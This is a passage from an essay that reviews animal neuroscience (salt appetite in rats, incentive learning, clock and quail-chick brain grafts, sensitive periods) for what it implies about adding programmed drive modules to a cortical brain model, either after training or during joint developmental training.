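The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when a system first meets a familiar cue after the swap. Zhang and colleagues predict that the cue's attractiveness changes immediately, as it did for the rats that had never lacked salt before. A homeostatic learner with cached values should behave as before until it has tried the outcome in its new state. Duriez and colleagues write that their framework also accounts for the immediate changes that incentive salience describes, but in their simulated rats the value of an action changes only after the rat has taken it.

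## Animals whose needs change after they have learned

Experiments on rats support both the immediate change that Zhang and colleagues predict and the delay expected of a learner with cached values. A rat's response to a cue for salt can reverse the first time its body seems to run short of sodium, but its rate of pressing a lever can stay the same until it has consumed the reward it earns in its new state. The pessimist's third premise, that some learned values do not follow a change of drive, is therefore true of only some behaviour, and a builder would want to know which.

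### Rats that had never needed salt

Laboratory rats normally get enough salt in their food. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave 12 adult rats a need for salt, which they had never had before. The solution they used was about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will rarely drink anything that salty, so a tube delivered it straight into each rat's mouth. Before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before sugar solution, and nothing followed a third. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

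The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any fluid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever hardly changed and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active in general.

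The rats tasted the salt again only after this test. They responded with the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show for pleasant tastes, about 40 times as often as before. But tasting it did not make the lever more attractive than it already was. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day they liked it.

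A cached value could not have produced this result, because everything the rats had experienced after the lever appeared had been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats must have remembered the taste of the salt separately from how bad it had been, and that their brains re-evaluated the remembered taste based on the new need. Earlier studies had found similar evidence: sodium-depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana drink that researchers had once paired with salt, and returned to places where they had tasted salt. Those studies did not establish whether the cue itself had become attractive, or whether the effect was strong enough to overcome intense disgust.

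In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Seeing the lever while sodium-depleted raised Fos by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Depletion alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. Fos also more than tripled in the orbitofrontal cortex, but that increase could be due to chance because there were so few animals. Robinson and Berridge do not describe a group that saw the lever while its sodium was normal, so it is unclear how much of the activity depended on the need.

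Dopamine neurons also respond differently to salt when a rat needs it. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded these neurons in six rats while a tone signalled a drink that was usually sugar and sometimes salt. When the rats had normal sodium, salt pushed dopamine activity below baseline. When they were low on sodium, salt produced larger peaks than sugar did. The same tone came before both drinks, so the experiment shows a changed response to the taste, not to a cue for it.

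The dopamine response doesn't seem to cause the appetite. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the rats wanted salt as much as before, and the researchers concluded that the switch from disgust to liking must arise elsewhere.

### A lever that kept its old value

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats could be much slower to act on a new need. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes their best-known design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and the chain. Sugar water relieves thirst much better than dry pellets do, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

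Other rats had received the sugar water and pellets while thirsty, before they saw the lever or chain. In the same test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Both groups had learned what the lever delivered, but only these rats had learned how good sugar water is to a thirsty rat. Learning this through experience is called *incentive learning*.

Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, found something similar in mice. The mice pressed a left lever to gain access to a right one, which delivered sugar solution. They learned this after only two hours without food, and the researchers then increased the fast to 16 hours. Some of the hungrier mice received free sugar for an hour, about 30 helpings, and others received none. The next day, with no sugar available, the mice that had tasted it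 in their hungrier state pressed the left lever more. Hunger alone did not have this effect, and neither did an hour in the training box without sugar. Tasting the sugar somewhere else worked about as well as tasting it in the box. (The difference between mice that had and had not tasted sugar was statistically significant but not overwhelming, with a p-value of 0.03.)

The learning also works in the other direction. Mice trained after 16 hours without food pressed less once they had tasted the sugar after a two-hour fast. However, every mouse in that experiment tasted the sugar, so the result does not show that the tasting was necessary.

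Baltz and colleagues then reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex only while the mice tasted the sugar. The mice's licking still changed with their hunger, so they apparently noticed that the sugar had become more or less appealing. But their later lever pressing did not reflect the change, so reducing activity during the tasting was enough to disrupt the learning.

This matters for post hoc attachment because the orbitofrontal cortex would be part of the cortical model. If a builder froze the model's connections and attached a hunger module, the simulated body might eagerly drink sugar solution already in its mouth but never learn to seek it. The mouse experiment suggests that cortex has to take part while the new reward is arriving, though it does not establish which connections change.

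Hunger and thirst seem to depend on incentive learning early in life. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe rat pups that looked for food when deprived of it only if they had eaten while deprived before. Thirsty pups had to learn about water in the same way. The first time young rats went without food, they ate too little afterwards to make up what they had lost, though they soon learned to eat more. A hungry adult's interest in food appears built in partly because it was learned so early. A hunger module attached to an adult cortical model might inherit some of that learning, but a module for an unfamiliar drive would have to start with roughly as little relevant learning as the pups had.

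### Why cues change before actions

In Balleine's 1992 study, rats pressed a lever to make food available and then pushed open a flap to reach it. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. Within a few seconds, the same animal was using an old value for the lever and a new one for the flap. The smell of food could explain this, but a follow-up in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning mattered only slightly for almost immediate consequences and more for distant ones.

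Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His new aversion had no effect on his plan to go to the market and only affected him once he got there.

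*Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation* (Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock, 2007) presents a computer model of how a cue's value could change without relearning. In the model, cells in the hypothalamus compare tastes, such as salty and sweet, with the body's current supply of the matching nutrients. The amygdala learns which food a visual cue predicts. When the cue appears, the amygdala and hypothalamus together compute the food's current value, and the amygdala sends the result to the orbitofrontal cortex to guide the choice. If the animal runs short of salt, the comparison in the hypothalamus changes, but the link between cue and food stays the same. In the 1980s, the psychologist Frederick Toates had proposed the general principle that a learned cue interacts with the body's state in much the same way as the food itself, which tastes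 better to a hungry person (*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*).

An action such as pressing a lever is less directly linked to the taste. Robinson and Berridge suggest that animals often choose actions based on remembered values, which change only after a new experience, while a sensory memory of saltiness can take on a new value at once.

There are exceptions on both sides. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* reports that after animals had eaten their fill of one reward, their dopamine responses to cues changed quickly, but through experience. And sodium depletion can make rats press a lever more without any retasting. Dickinson and a colleague examined the sodium exception in 1983. For half the rats, the lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the other half, the lever opened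 the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the researchers depleted the rats of sodium and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often, so they were not pressing because they remembered that it led to salt. But their pressing depended on the depletion and on how often they had tasted salt water during training.

The cage as a whole seems to have reminded the rats of salt, and pressing the lever was a way to act on that reminder. Someone building a cortical model could easily misread a similar result. If the model became more active after its new drive was switched on, it might be pursuing the drive's goal, or it might be repeating familiar behavior more vigorously.

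### Byrnes's explanation and the replies to it

Byrnes accounts for both sets of experiments with his Thought Assessors. Some of these learned circuits predict specific bodily events, such as the reaction to a salty taste. A much larger group predicts how good things are overall, which he calls *valence*. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he suggests that the salt lever produced the same prediction of salt before and after the injections, but that the hypothalamus and brainstem responded to it differently because they contain an innate rule that salt is good when sodium is low.

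The thirsty rats at the lever and chain could not benefit from such a rule, because no prediction of drinking reached the steering subsystem while they were choosing. They had to rely on learned valence, and they had never learned a valence for sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes thinks the specific predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction, while valence extends to much earlier steps in a plan. The rat's brain therefore contained all the information it needed, but it stored the knowledge that the lever led to sugar water separately from the rule that drinking relieves thirst.

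If he is right, signal fit largely determines how soon value fit can follow. A module that receives a prediction of the specific thing it rewards can change the system's behaviour straight away, while one that detects an outcome only when it arrives can do so only after the system has relearned the outcome's valence.

Byrnes is not fully sure of this. He proposed an earlier version in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), and later acknowledged that, on a naive reading, it implied that rats should succeed in the incentive learning experiments without practice. He also conceded that it is odd for rats to nibble the salt lever, since the lever never did anything. He guesses that when the brainstem expects something very good, it adds vigour to whatever the rat is attending to.

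Byrnes raises another doubt about the salt experiment. The rats may at times have been very slightly short of salt, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty, so they could have generalised from ordinary meals. This is plausible because something similar may have happened with sugar water. When another laboratory repeated the lever-and-chain experiment with weaker sugar water, thirsty rats favoured it without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result, and suggested that weak sugar water tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes thinks generalisation is the less likely explanation for salt. If it were correct, though, we could learn little from the experiment about a drive that an animal had never felt, even slightly.

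One reader of the 2020 post replied that the rats' behaviour needed no special mechanism, because a planning program that can calculate the reward for a situation it has never been in would also head for the salt. Byrnes answered that this works only if the planner has direct access to the reward function. In a brain, reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and millions of cells, so the cortex probably has to estimate it from past rewards, as MuZero does.

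Both seem right, and the disagreement is useful to someone building such a model. The cortical model could send an imagined outcome to a programmed drive module, which would return the outcome's current value. A rat's hypothalamus may be unable to do this for distant plans. With such a module, the thirsty rat in the lever-and-chain experiment would not have needed to taste the outcome again. This would work only as well as the model could describe the imagined outcome in a form the module could use.

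A reader of the later post pointed out that the short reach of specific predictions could have several causes. Credit for a salty taste might spread back to earlier events only slowly during learning, or the circuit that predicts salt might be too small to recognise a complicated plan that ends in salt. In the second case, a builder could extend the reach of a new drive by giving it a larger predictor.

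### Habits that outlast the outcome's value

Retasting does not always help. Researchers test for habits by *devaluation*. After training, they make an outcome less desirable, for example by feeding an animal its fill or making it associate the food with sickness, and then see whether the animal still works for that outcome. In an early experiment, Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that, after very long training, rats keep pressing a lever for something they no longer want. Burton and Balleine define a habit as an action that a stimulus triggers directly, without any representation of the outcome. In Byrnes's account, repetition has made the idea of pressing the lever appealing in itself, so the rat need not think about the food.

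Such a habit would be hard to change with a drive added after training. To stop the woman turning left at the corner, the new drive would have to make her think about where she was going, or punish the turn often enough to weaken the habit.

Researchers have had trouble producing habits of this kind in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people who had practised a button-pressing task for several days kept pressing for a snack after they had eaten until they were tired of it, while people with less practice pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through extended training. Their participants seem to have kept track of what their actions were for.

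This is moderately good news for a builder, since it suggests that repetition alone doesn't quickly stop people from adjusting their behaviour when the value of an outcome changes. But a few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with twenty years of walking the same way home. The experiments also put people in an unfamiliar setting where they had reason to pay attention. The results therefore cast much more doubt on how quickly people form habits than on whether they have them.

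### Motives that seem to outlive their drives

In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport made the broader claim that adult motives often grow out of simpler drives and then become independent of them. He called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples is a sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living from it, and who still longs for it years later, when he is a wealthy banker and no longer needs the wages. If Allport is right, a recorded person's attachment to the sea might persist in a cortical model long after a builder had removed every drive that produced it.

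However, the banker is weak evidence for this. Going to sea probably also gave him company, adventure and the respect of his shipmates, which he may still want. His longing may also have survived because he stays in the city. If he went back to sea and found it cold and dull, his old estimate of its value might fall, as the cached value of company fell in the café. People do keep wanting things after their original reasons have gone, but calling this functional autonomy doesn't explain why some motives persist and others fade.

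In a more controlled study, Jay Rosenblatt and Lester Aronson (1958) castrated male cats, which removed their main source of testosterone, and tracked how their sexual behaviour declined. Males that had mated before the operation generally remained sexually active for longer than those that had not. The hormonal change was the same for both groups, so the experience of mating seems to have helped the behaviour persist.

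It is less clear that the behaviour survived without its drive. Castration removes a hormone, but the brain circuits it acted on remain and may lose their sensitivity slowly. Mating might have made these circuits less dependent on testosterone, in which case the experienced cats still had a sexual drive and were not just repeating a routine. Experienced cats are also more skilful, so a weaker drive might be enough to get them to mate. And sexual behaviour did decline after the operation, which is hard to reconcile with a fully independent motive.

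A builder could run a cleaner version of this experiment, because a programmed drive can be set to exactly zero. Any remaining sexual behaviour would then have to come from residual motivation. The results in cats suggest that a model of someone with more sexual experience would show more of this behaviour.

### How far the salt result applies to other drives

Robinson and Berridge chose a need that their rats had never experienced, the need for salt, in order to rule out learning. This choice could not rule out inheritance, because sodium is scarce in many natural habitats and wild animals often run short of it. Over generations, rats that found salt in time left descendants with circuits ready to recognise the shortage.

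Rats inherit extensive machinery for salt appetite. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control of Sodium Appetite* describes two hormones, angiotensin II and aldosterone, that together increase rats' appetite for salt more than either does alone. Duriez and colleagues note that sodium depletion changes responses to the taste of sodium from the hindbrain up to the striatum, and that disrupting either the taste or the signal of need impairs the appetite. Salt appetite may even be more robust than thirst. When Verharen and colleagues shut down the nucleus accumbens, rats licked water only about four times an hour, but sodium-depleted rats still licked salt solution more than 300 times.

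No circuit in the human brain evolved to respond to a company's bank balance or the strength of a magnetic field. To add a foreign drive like these, the builder would have to write a rule like the one that evolved for salt, then connect it to predictions in the cortical model. Writing the rule is perhaps the easier half. The predictions depend on knowledge fit, which the rats had because they had tasted the salt at least 50 times and their taste receptors identified it reliably.

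The salt experiment is therefore better evidence about restoring a missing human drive than about inventing a new one. It still shows that an animal can learn a fact about the world while a drive is inactive and use it when the drive first becomes active. That sequence doesn't require the drive to have evolved, as long as the module and the cortical model have the right connections.

A new drive might also share machinery with the old ones. Burton and Balleine describe an experiment in which rats learned that one cue predicted water, and then saw that cue together with a second one just before food arrived. The rats learned less about the second cue than they otherwise would have, as if they already expected something good because of the first. Rewards as different as food and water thus seem to share a system for anticipating good things, and a module might be able to use that system for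 a reward no human has wanted.

A shared signal can cause problems if it is too general. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all needs add to a single drive that strengthens whatever an animal has learned to do. Researchers found some support for this, since thirst could partly sustain responses that rats had learned when hungry. A new drive that mainly produced general excitement might likewise strengthen the recorded people's old habits before it taught the system to do anything new.

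If a drive has no direct access to predictions of its outcomes, it could still come to influence choices through incentive learning, but more slowly. The system would have to experience each important outcome while the new drive was active and the relevant cortex could still change. For sugar solution, an hour and about 30 helpings were enough to change what the mice did the next day. Learning the value of a friendship under a new drive for company could take years, and until then the system would choose its friends by its old values.

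## Brain tissue grafted into adults and into embryos

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly altered signals from an animal's own drive cells. Surgeons have also replaced some of those cells with tissue from another animal, sometimes of another species. They operated on adults, which had already done much of their learning, and on embryos, whose brains had barely begun to form. These grafts are the closest biological parallel to the choice between post hoc attachment and joint developmental training.

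### A new clock for an adult hamster

A hamster in constant darkness still starts running on its wheel about once every 24 hours. The suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, controls this rhythm. If researchers destroy it, the hamster runs at irregular times for the rest of its life. In *Circadian rhythmicity restored by neural transplant*, Lehman, Silver and colleagues (1987) implanted tissue from this nucleus, taken from hamster fetuses, into adults whose own had been destroyed, and the daily rhythm of activity returned. Such grafts restore a clear rhythm in about 80% of hosts, according to the review *Circadian rhythms revealed*.

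A clock sends a state signal, as a drive module would also have to, and influences when an animal sleeps, feeds and moves. It is not strictly a drive, because it doesn't make any outcome rewarding.

*Transplanted suprachiasmatic nucleus determines circadian period* (Ralph, Foster and colleagues, 1990) showed that the restored rhythm came from the graft, rather than from the host's brain recovering a rhythm of its own. The experiment used hamsters with a mutation that shortens their daily cycle to about 22 hours with one copy and 20 with two. The restored rhythm always had the donor's period, whichever strain the graft came from, even when the host had lived its whole life with a different period.

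Those hosts had previously had a working clock. Researchers have also implanted normal clock tissue in mice that lacked a clock gene and had no working clock anywhere in their bodies. *Time-Restricted G-Protein Signaling Pathways via GPR176, Gz, and RGS16* describes how these mice also gained a daily rhythm of activity. This goes further than switching on hunger in mice that had been hungry many times, because the mice given clock tissue had never had the clock's signal before. But they had inherited the circuits that respond to it.

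### How little wiring the clock needs

Fetal clock tissue grows fibres into the brain around it, so researchers presumed that it worked by forming new connections. In 1996 a team tested this by implanting the tissue in hamsters inside a porous capsule that let chemicals through but blocked nerve fibres. The hamsters still regained a rhythm, although *Non-visual opsins and their role in circadian photoentrainment* reports that the capsule restored only some of their daily patterns of activity.

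This is about the easiest case of signal fit. The clock's output can be a single quantity that rises and falls over a day, and the same chemical can reach every cell that responds to it. A general level of hunger or tiredness might work similarly, but a signal that one particular person is a friend could not, because it depends on which cortical cells represent that person. The clock also needs no information from the cortex to keep time, so the grafts tested only whether a brain could respond to a new module, not whether the module could read signals from the brain.

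Even the clock needed more than a chemical signal to drive some daily rhythms. Hamsters with successful grafts ran on schedule but had no daily cycle in two adrenal hormones and lacked the usual night-time rise in melatonin. *The cost of circadian desynchrony* reports that grafts restored daily rhythms of gene activity in the liver and kidney but not in the heart or spleen. The graft probably has to form particular nerve connections to control some of these organs, and it may fail to form them in an adult.

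Grafted fragments of the nucleus restored rhythms only if they included one small cluster of cells that contain the protein calbindin. Someone copying a drive into a brain model might likewise need only part of its circuitry, but would have to know which part.

Grafts for other hypothalamic signals have worked less well. *Effects of Hypocretin/Orexin Cell Transplantation on Narcoleptic-Like Sleep Behavior in Rats* concerns rats that had lost the cells that make orexin, a neuropeptide that helps keep animals awake. Three weeks after the rats received replacement cells, their waking time did not differ significantly from that of undamaged rats with the same graft. They still had more REM sleep, the stage associated with dreaming, during the dark hours when rats are usually active. The comparison involved only 16 rats, so the lack of other significant differences is weak evidence that the rest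 of their sleep was normal.

### When the old clock is still running

Vogelbaum and Menaker (1992), in *Temporal chimeras produced by hypothalamic transplants*, destroyed only part of the clock in normal hamsters and then added a graft from the 20-hour strain. The animals' activity had both periods at once, so the new signal had reached the brain without replacing the old one. Clocks with periods of 20 and 24 hours coincide only once every five days, and at other times they promote activity at different hours.

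A cortical model trained on recordings would be closer to a hamster that had lost its whole clock, but any motivation left in the model could act like a surviving fragment of that clock. Adding a hunger module might then produce a system driven sometimes by the old motivation and sometimes by the new module. The hamster results suggest that the builder should find and suppress the old motivation first, rather than rely on the new module to override it.

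Animals can tolerate clock cells of two speeds if they grow up with them. In *The Cell-Autonomous Clock of VIP Receptor VPAC2 Cells Regulates Period and Coherence*, researchers bred mice whose suprachiasmatic nucleus contained both fast and normal cells. The mixture did not harm the quality of the animals' daily rhythms, and one group of cells could set the pace. In a similar strain, described in *Circadian Chimeric Mice Reveal an Interplay*, the nucleus as a whole and the mice themselves both had a cycle of about 24 hours.

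The arrangement of the cells, rather than the age of the brain, might explain why these mice reconciled two signals and adults with grafts did not. The cells in these mice were neighbours in one nucleus, where they could synchronise with each other, whereas a graft is a separate piece of tissue.

Sollars, Kimble and Pickard (1995), in *Restoration of circadian behavior by anterior hypothalamic heterografts*, implanted fetal tissue from other species in hamsters without a circadian clock. Rat tissue gave the hamsters a rhythm, but its period was typical of neither rats nor hamsters. Fetal rat tissue grafted into rats seldom produces a normal rat period either, so the odd period may come from how the tissue develops after a graft rather than from a compromise between the foreign clock and its host.

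### Quail tissue in chick embryos

Clock grafts put young tissue into a fully developed brain, but in the 1980s researchers began to hatch chicks whose brains had been part quail almost from the start. In *Application of the quail-chick chimera system to the study of brain development*, Balaban, Teillet and Le Douarin (1988) operated on chick embryos on about the second day of incubation. They replaced a section of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, with the matching section from a quail embryo. At that age the cells are committed to becoming brain, but almost certainly not to a final cell type or circuit. If surgeons remove a section without replacing it, the embryo dies.

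Chickens and quail crow differently. A chicken usually makes one continuous sound and holds its head fairly still, while a quail makes two or three sounds and bobs its head 4 to 20 times a second. Neither bird seems to learn its crow by imitation, and a dose of testosterone makes chicks of both species crow within days of hatching. Balaban (1997), in *Changes in multiple brain regions underlie species differences*, used these features of crowing to find out which pieces of quail brain transferred which parts of the behaviour.

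| Tissue grafted into the chick | Birds | Sound of the crow | Head movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quail midbrain with neighbouring regions | 2 | Quail timing | Chicken |
| Quail front third of midbrain, with the region ahead of it | 2 | Chicken | Chicken |
| Quail back third of midbrain, with the front of the hindbrain | 2 | Chicken | Chicken |
| Quail brainstem just above the effective area | 2 | Chicken | Chicken |
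| Quail lower brainstem | 13 | Chicken | Quail |
| Chicken lower brainstem (control) | 3 | Chicken | Chicken |

All 13 chicks with a quail lower brainstem bobbed their heads like quail, but only while crowing. When they yawned, they moved their heads like any other chick, although they were presumably using some of the same quail motor cells. So the chicken parts of the brain could evidently signal that a crow was under way, and the quail parts could respond. Chicks with longer crows also bobbed for longer.

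Balaban's later review, *Brain switching* (2005), calls the sound and movement perfectly integrated in time, but the 1997 measurements suggest they were less well integrated. Many of the birds' earliest crows broke off for 20 to 30 milliseconds at a time while the head was moving, and from the fourth day after hatching their crows were shorter than those of normal chickens. Balaban suspected that quail head movements were interrupting a chicken sound. The graft and the host could exchange signals and still interfere with each other, because each had evolved to work with its own species' nervous system.

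The two chicks with midbrain grafts crowed with the timing of a quail but without the finer changes in pitch and loudness, which accompany the head bobs in quail.

### A preference for another species' call

A second series of quail-chick grafts involved something closer to a drive than crowing, since a drive is more like a reason to move than a movement itself. When danger threatens, a hen gives a particular call and her chicks rush towards her. Quail do the same with a different call. Balaban and colleagues hatched both species out of earshot of any adult and then played the two calls at the same time. Most of the young birds preferred their own species' call, a minority had no preference, and none preferred the other species' call.

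Balaban writes that he, Kevin Long and Grace Kennedy searched the whole brain for tissue that could reverse this. They found it where the midbrain meets the diencephalon, the region that includes the hypothalamus and thalamus. Every chick with quail tissue in that area approached the quail call, and as a group they favoured it more strongly than ordinary quail did. The chicks' own voices did not change, so they probably had not learned the preference by listening to themselves.

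The effective area does not seem to include any known hearing centre, so the graft probably did not simply give the chicks quail hearing. It may instead have changed how much the call mattered to them. Long, Kennedy and colleagues examined 18 brain areas in normal day-old chicks and quail (*Auditory stimulus-induced changes in immediate-early gene expression*, 2002). Calls from a bird's own species produced slightly more activity in most of these areas, and no single area stood out. A small region may therefore influence responses across much of the brain, though these birds had no grafts.

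This result is encouraging for joint developmental training. Cells from another species, in a part of the brain that Byrnes would assign to the steering subsystem, gave the chicks a preference that no normal chick had. The rest of the brain developed around those cells, and the chicks acted on the preference. Byrnes's division also fits the finding that quail forebrain grafts left crowing unchanged. But running to a call soon after hatching requires very little learning, so the result doesn't show whether the chicks would have built lifelong values around the new preference. That would be hard to test because chicks may later reject quail tissue, which is why Balaban recorded crowing for only the first week.

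Operations on amphibian larvae suggest what can happen when a drive does not suit the body. Balaban summarises informal reports that Paul Pietsch gave 12 salamander larvae the brains of frog tadpoles. Salamander larvae eat meat, while these tadpoles eat algae. Eight of the animals never regained consciousness. The other four could stand and swim, and they would inspect a worm, but they never ate one in more than two months of daily offers, so Pietsch had to force-feed them. Salamander larvae given another salamander's brain were eating normally after about three weeks. So were larvae in which he had replaced only the cerebral hemispheres with a frog's, which suggests that the problem lay in deeper parts of the brain. Four animals in an informal report are weak evidence, and the brains were already well developed when Pietsch moved them.

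### Forebrains exchanged between the sexes

Grafted brain tissue can be a poor match for the body even when it comes from the same species. In *Male Japanese quails with female brains do not show male sexual behaviors*, Gahr (2003) exchanged the forebrains, including the hypothalamus, of male and female quail embryos before their sexes had begun to differ. Of 52 embryos that reached the tenth day, 17 hatched. Females with male forebrains developed normal ovaries and sexual behaviour. Males with female forebrains crowed as adults but did not try to mate, even after long periods with receptive females.

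They also had shrunken testes and little testosterone. The hypothalamus controls the testes through a hormone called GnRH, and males need more of it than females do. Gahr attributes the males' condition to a female hypothalamus releasing too little GnRH to keep an adult male's testes working. *The mechanisms underlying sexual differentiation of behavior and physiology* (Maekawa, Tsukahara and colleagues, 2014) likewise attributes the missing mating behaviour to low testosterone. Low testosterone may not fully explain it, since male crowing also depends on a product of testosterone and these males did crow, although crowing may require less of it.

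If the hormonal explanation is right, the males' brains may have been capable of sexual behaviour. In that case, the foreign hypothalamus set a hormone level suited to a different body, and developing together with the host did not correct it. A builder could make the same mistake by using a hunger module with set points from a body much smaller than the simulated one. Training the cortical model alongside that module from the start would make the model better at getting food, but the target amount would still be wrong.

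The experiment provides less evidence about how a cortex adapts to foreign drives, because the hypothalamus and the bird's equivalent of cortex came from the same donor. Only the body and the lower brain were foreign to them.

### Rat neurons in mouse brains

Two studies from 2024 began even earlier, in the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms a few days after fertilisation. *Crossing species boundaries in regenerative neuroscience with rat–mouse brain chimeras* (Pluchino and Lombardi, 2024) reviews both. Huang and colleagues deleted a gene without which mice form no forebrain and die soon after birth, then injected rat stem cells to supply the missing tissue. Of the 417 resulting animals, 401 had a partly rat forebrain and 16 had an entirely rat one. They grew and behaved normally. The rat cells developed at the pace of a mouse, but their gene activity remained much like that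 of cells in an ordinary rat.

Joining a rat forebrain to a mouse brainstem only partly tests whether a builder could combine a cortex with foreign drives. The forebrain includes the hypothalamus as well as the cortex, so some of the drives may have come from the rat too. Normal behaviour is also a coarse test, because rats and mice have so much in common.

The second study restored a missing sense rather than a drive, but it bears on whether to remove an old source before adding a new one. Throesch and colleagues used two kinds of mice that could not smell food. In one kind they had eliminated the olfactory sensory neurons, and in the other they had silenced these neurons but left them in place. Rat cells partly restored the ability to find food in the mice whose neurons had been eliminated, but not in those whose neurons had been silenced. Throesch and colleagues suggest that the rat cells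 may have contributed too little to some brains, and that the two species may differ in how their neurons connect. Another possibility is that the silent mouse neurons still occupied connections that the rat neurons needed. If so, turning an old drive down to zero would not always be enough, and the builder might also have to free the connections it used.

### Why age is hard to isolate

The embryos' brains formed detailed connections with foreign tissue, good enough for a chicken brain to start a quail's head movement only at the right moment. The adult hamsters mostly did not need such connections. When an adult host needed more than a general chemical signal, as it seems to for the hormone cycles, the graft was often not enough. This is modest evidence in favour of joint developmental training for drives that depend on specific wiring. For a drive that works through a simple, widespread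 signal, the hamster results give no reason to think that late attachment is a serious handicap.

The embryonic results probably look better than they should, because only the survivors could be tested for behaviour. In one of Huang and colleagues' procedures, 956 blastocysts yielded eight animals with the intended mixture of cells, and two of those lived past two weeks. Throesch and colleagues made about 900 chimeras over four years to get enough animals for their tests. A software builder could also discard failures, but each failed attempt at joint training might waste an entire simulated childhood. A failed attachment would leave the original cortical model intact.

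Quail and chick are also relatively similar, as *Neural crest and the origin of species-specific pattern* points out, and most of what a chick's brain had to connect with was tissue much like its own. In the most ambitious bird graft, described in *Interspecies Avian Brain Chimeras*, Chen, Balaban and Jarvis (2012) put the front part of the forebrain from zebra finches, which learn their songs, into embryos of quail, which don't. The tissues fused and the major fibre pathways connected them. The finch tissue also grew larger than it would have in a finch, so the host had altered its development. The researchers ended the experiment before hatching, so nobody knows how such a bird would have behaved.

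The adult and embryo experiments also differed in more than the age of the host. The adults received clock tissue, while the embryos received circuits for movement or for recognising a call, or whole forebrains. No study gave the same foreign drive to both adults and embryos. The adults' grafts also came from fetuses, so an adult brain was adjusting to a young module that could still grow. An adult brain might do worse with an adult module.

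The call preference would be a good test case. Researchers could put the effective quail tissue into chick embryos and into young chickens that had spent weeks running to a hen. If the older birds ignored the quail call, the tissue might have failed to connect, or it might have connected but been overridden by what the birds had learned from the hen. Recording from the graft and its targets while the call played could help distinguish these explanations. A builder could run the same check on a drive module that seemed to have no effect.

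## Sensitive periods and drives that arrive late

The pessimist's fourth premise is that a drive attached late misses developmental windows. For example, chickens that had spent weeks running to a hen might ignore the quail call after a graft simply because they were too old. Brains certainly have such windows. A *sensitive period* is a stretch of development when experience or a signal has effects that are weaker or absent later. Researchers call it *critical* when the limit is strict. The premise matters to a builder only if one of these periods affects whether a drive works and something like it exists in software.

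### How a window opens and closes

Vision is the textbook example of a sensitive period. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in young kittens. Most cells in a cat's primary visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. After about a week of closure at four or five weeks of age, nearly all of them responded only to the open eye. The closed eye was healthy, but the kitten could barely see with it. Closing an adult cat's eye for months had little effect on these cells.

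The sensitive period in the visual cortex begins after birth, when the cortex's inhibitory cells mature. Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice with weak inhibition, whose cortex never responded normally when one eye was closed. Diazepam (Valium), which strengthens inhibition, started the sensitive period in these mice, even in adults. The period therefore depends more on the state of the circuit than on the animal's age.

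Several mechanisms later close the sensitive period. A mesh of proteins and sugars forms around many inhibitory cells and stabilises their connections, and a protein called Lynx1 dampens the effect of the neuromodulator acetylcholine. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats with an enzyme, and closing one eye then changed the cortex again. Results in people are more modest, since adults who grew up with one weak eye can improve its sight through intensive practice but seldom recover completely.

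Another sensitive period affects a drive more directly. Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues (2019) let mice spend time with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another. Adolescents came to prefer the bedding they had shared, but this effect faded in adulthood. A single dose of MDMA restored it for about two weeks, and the restoration required oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens. Adult mice are still sociable, but they seem less able to learn to prefer a new place because they had company there. Similarly, a sociability module attached late might deliver its rewards on time, but the system might learn very little from them.

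When a drive arrives late, a sensitive period might already have ended in the circuit that computes the drive, in the cortex that has to learn about it, or in the connections between the two. Most of the evidence about drives concerns the circuit and its connections.

### Hunger neurons that a newborn can do without

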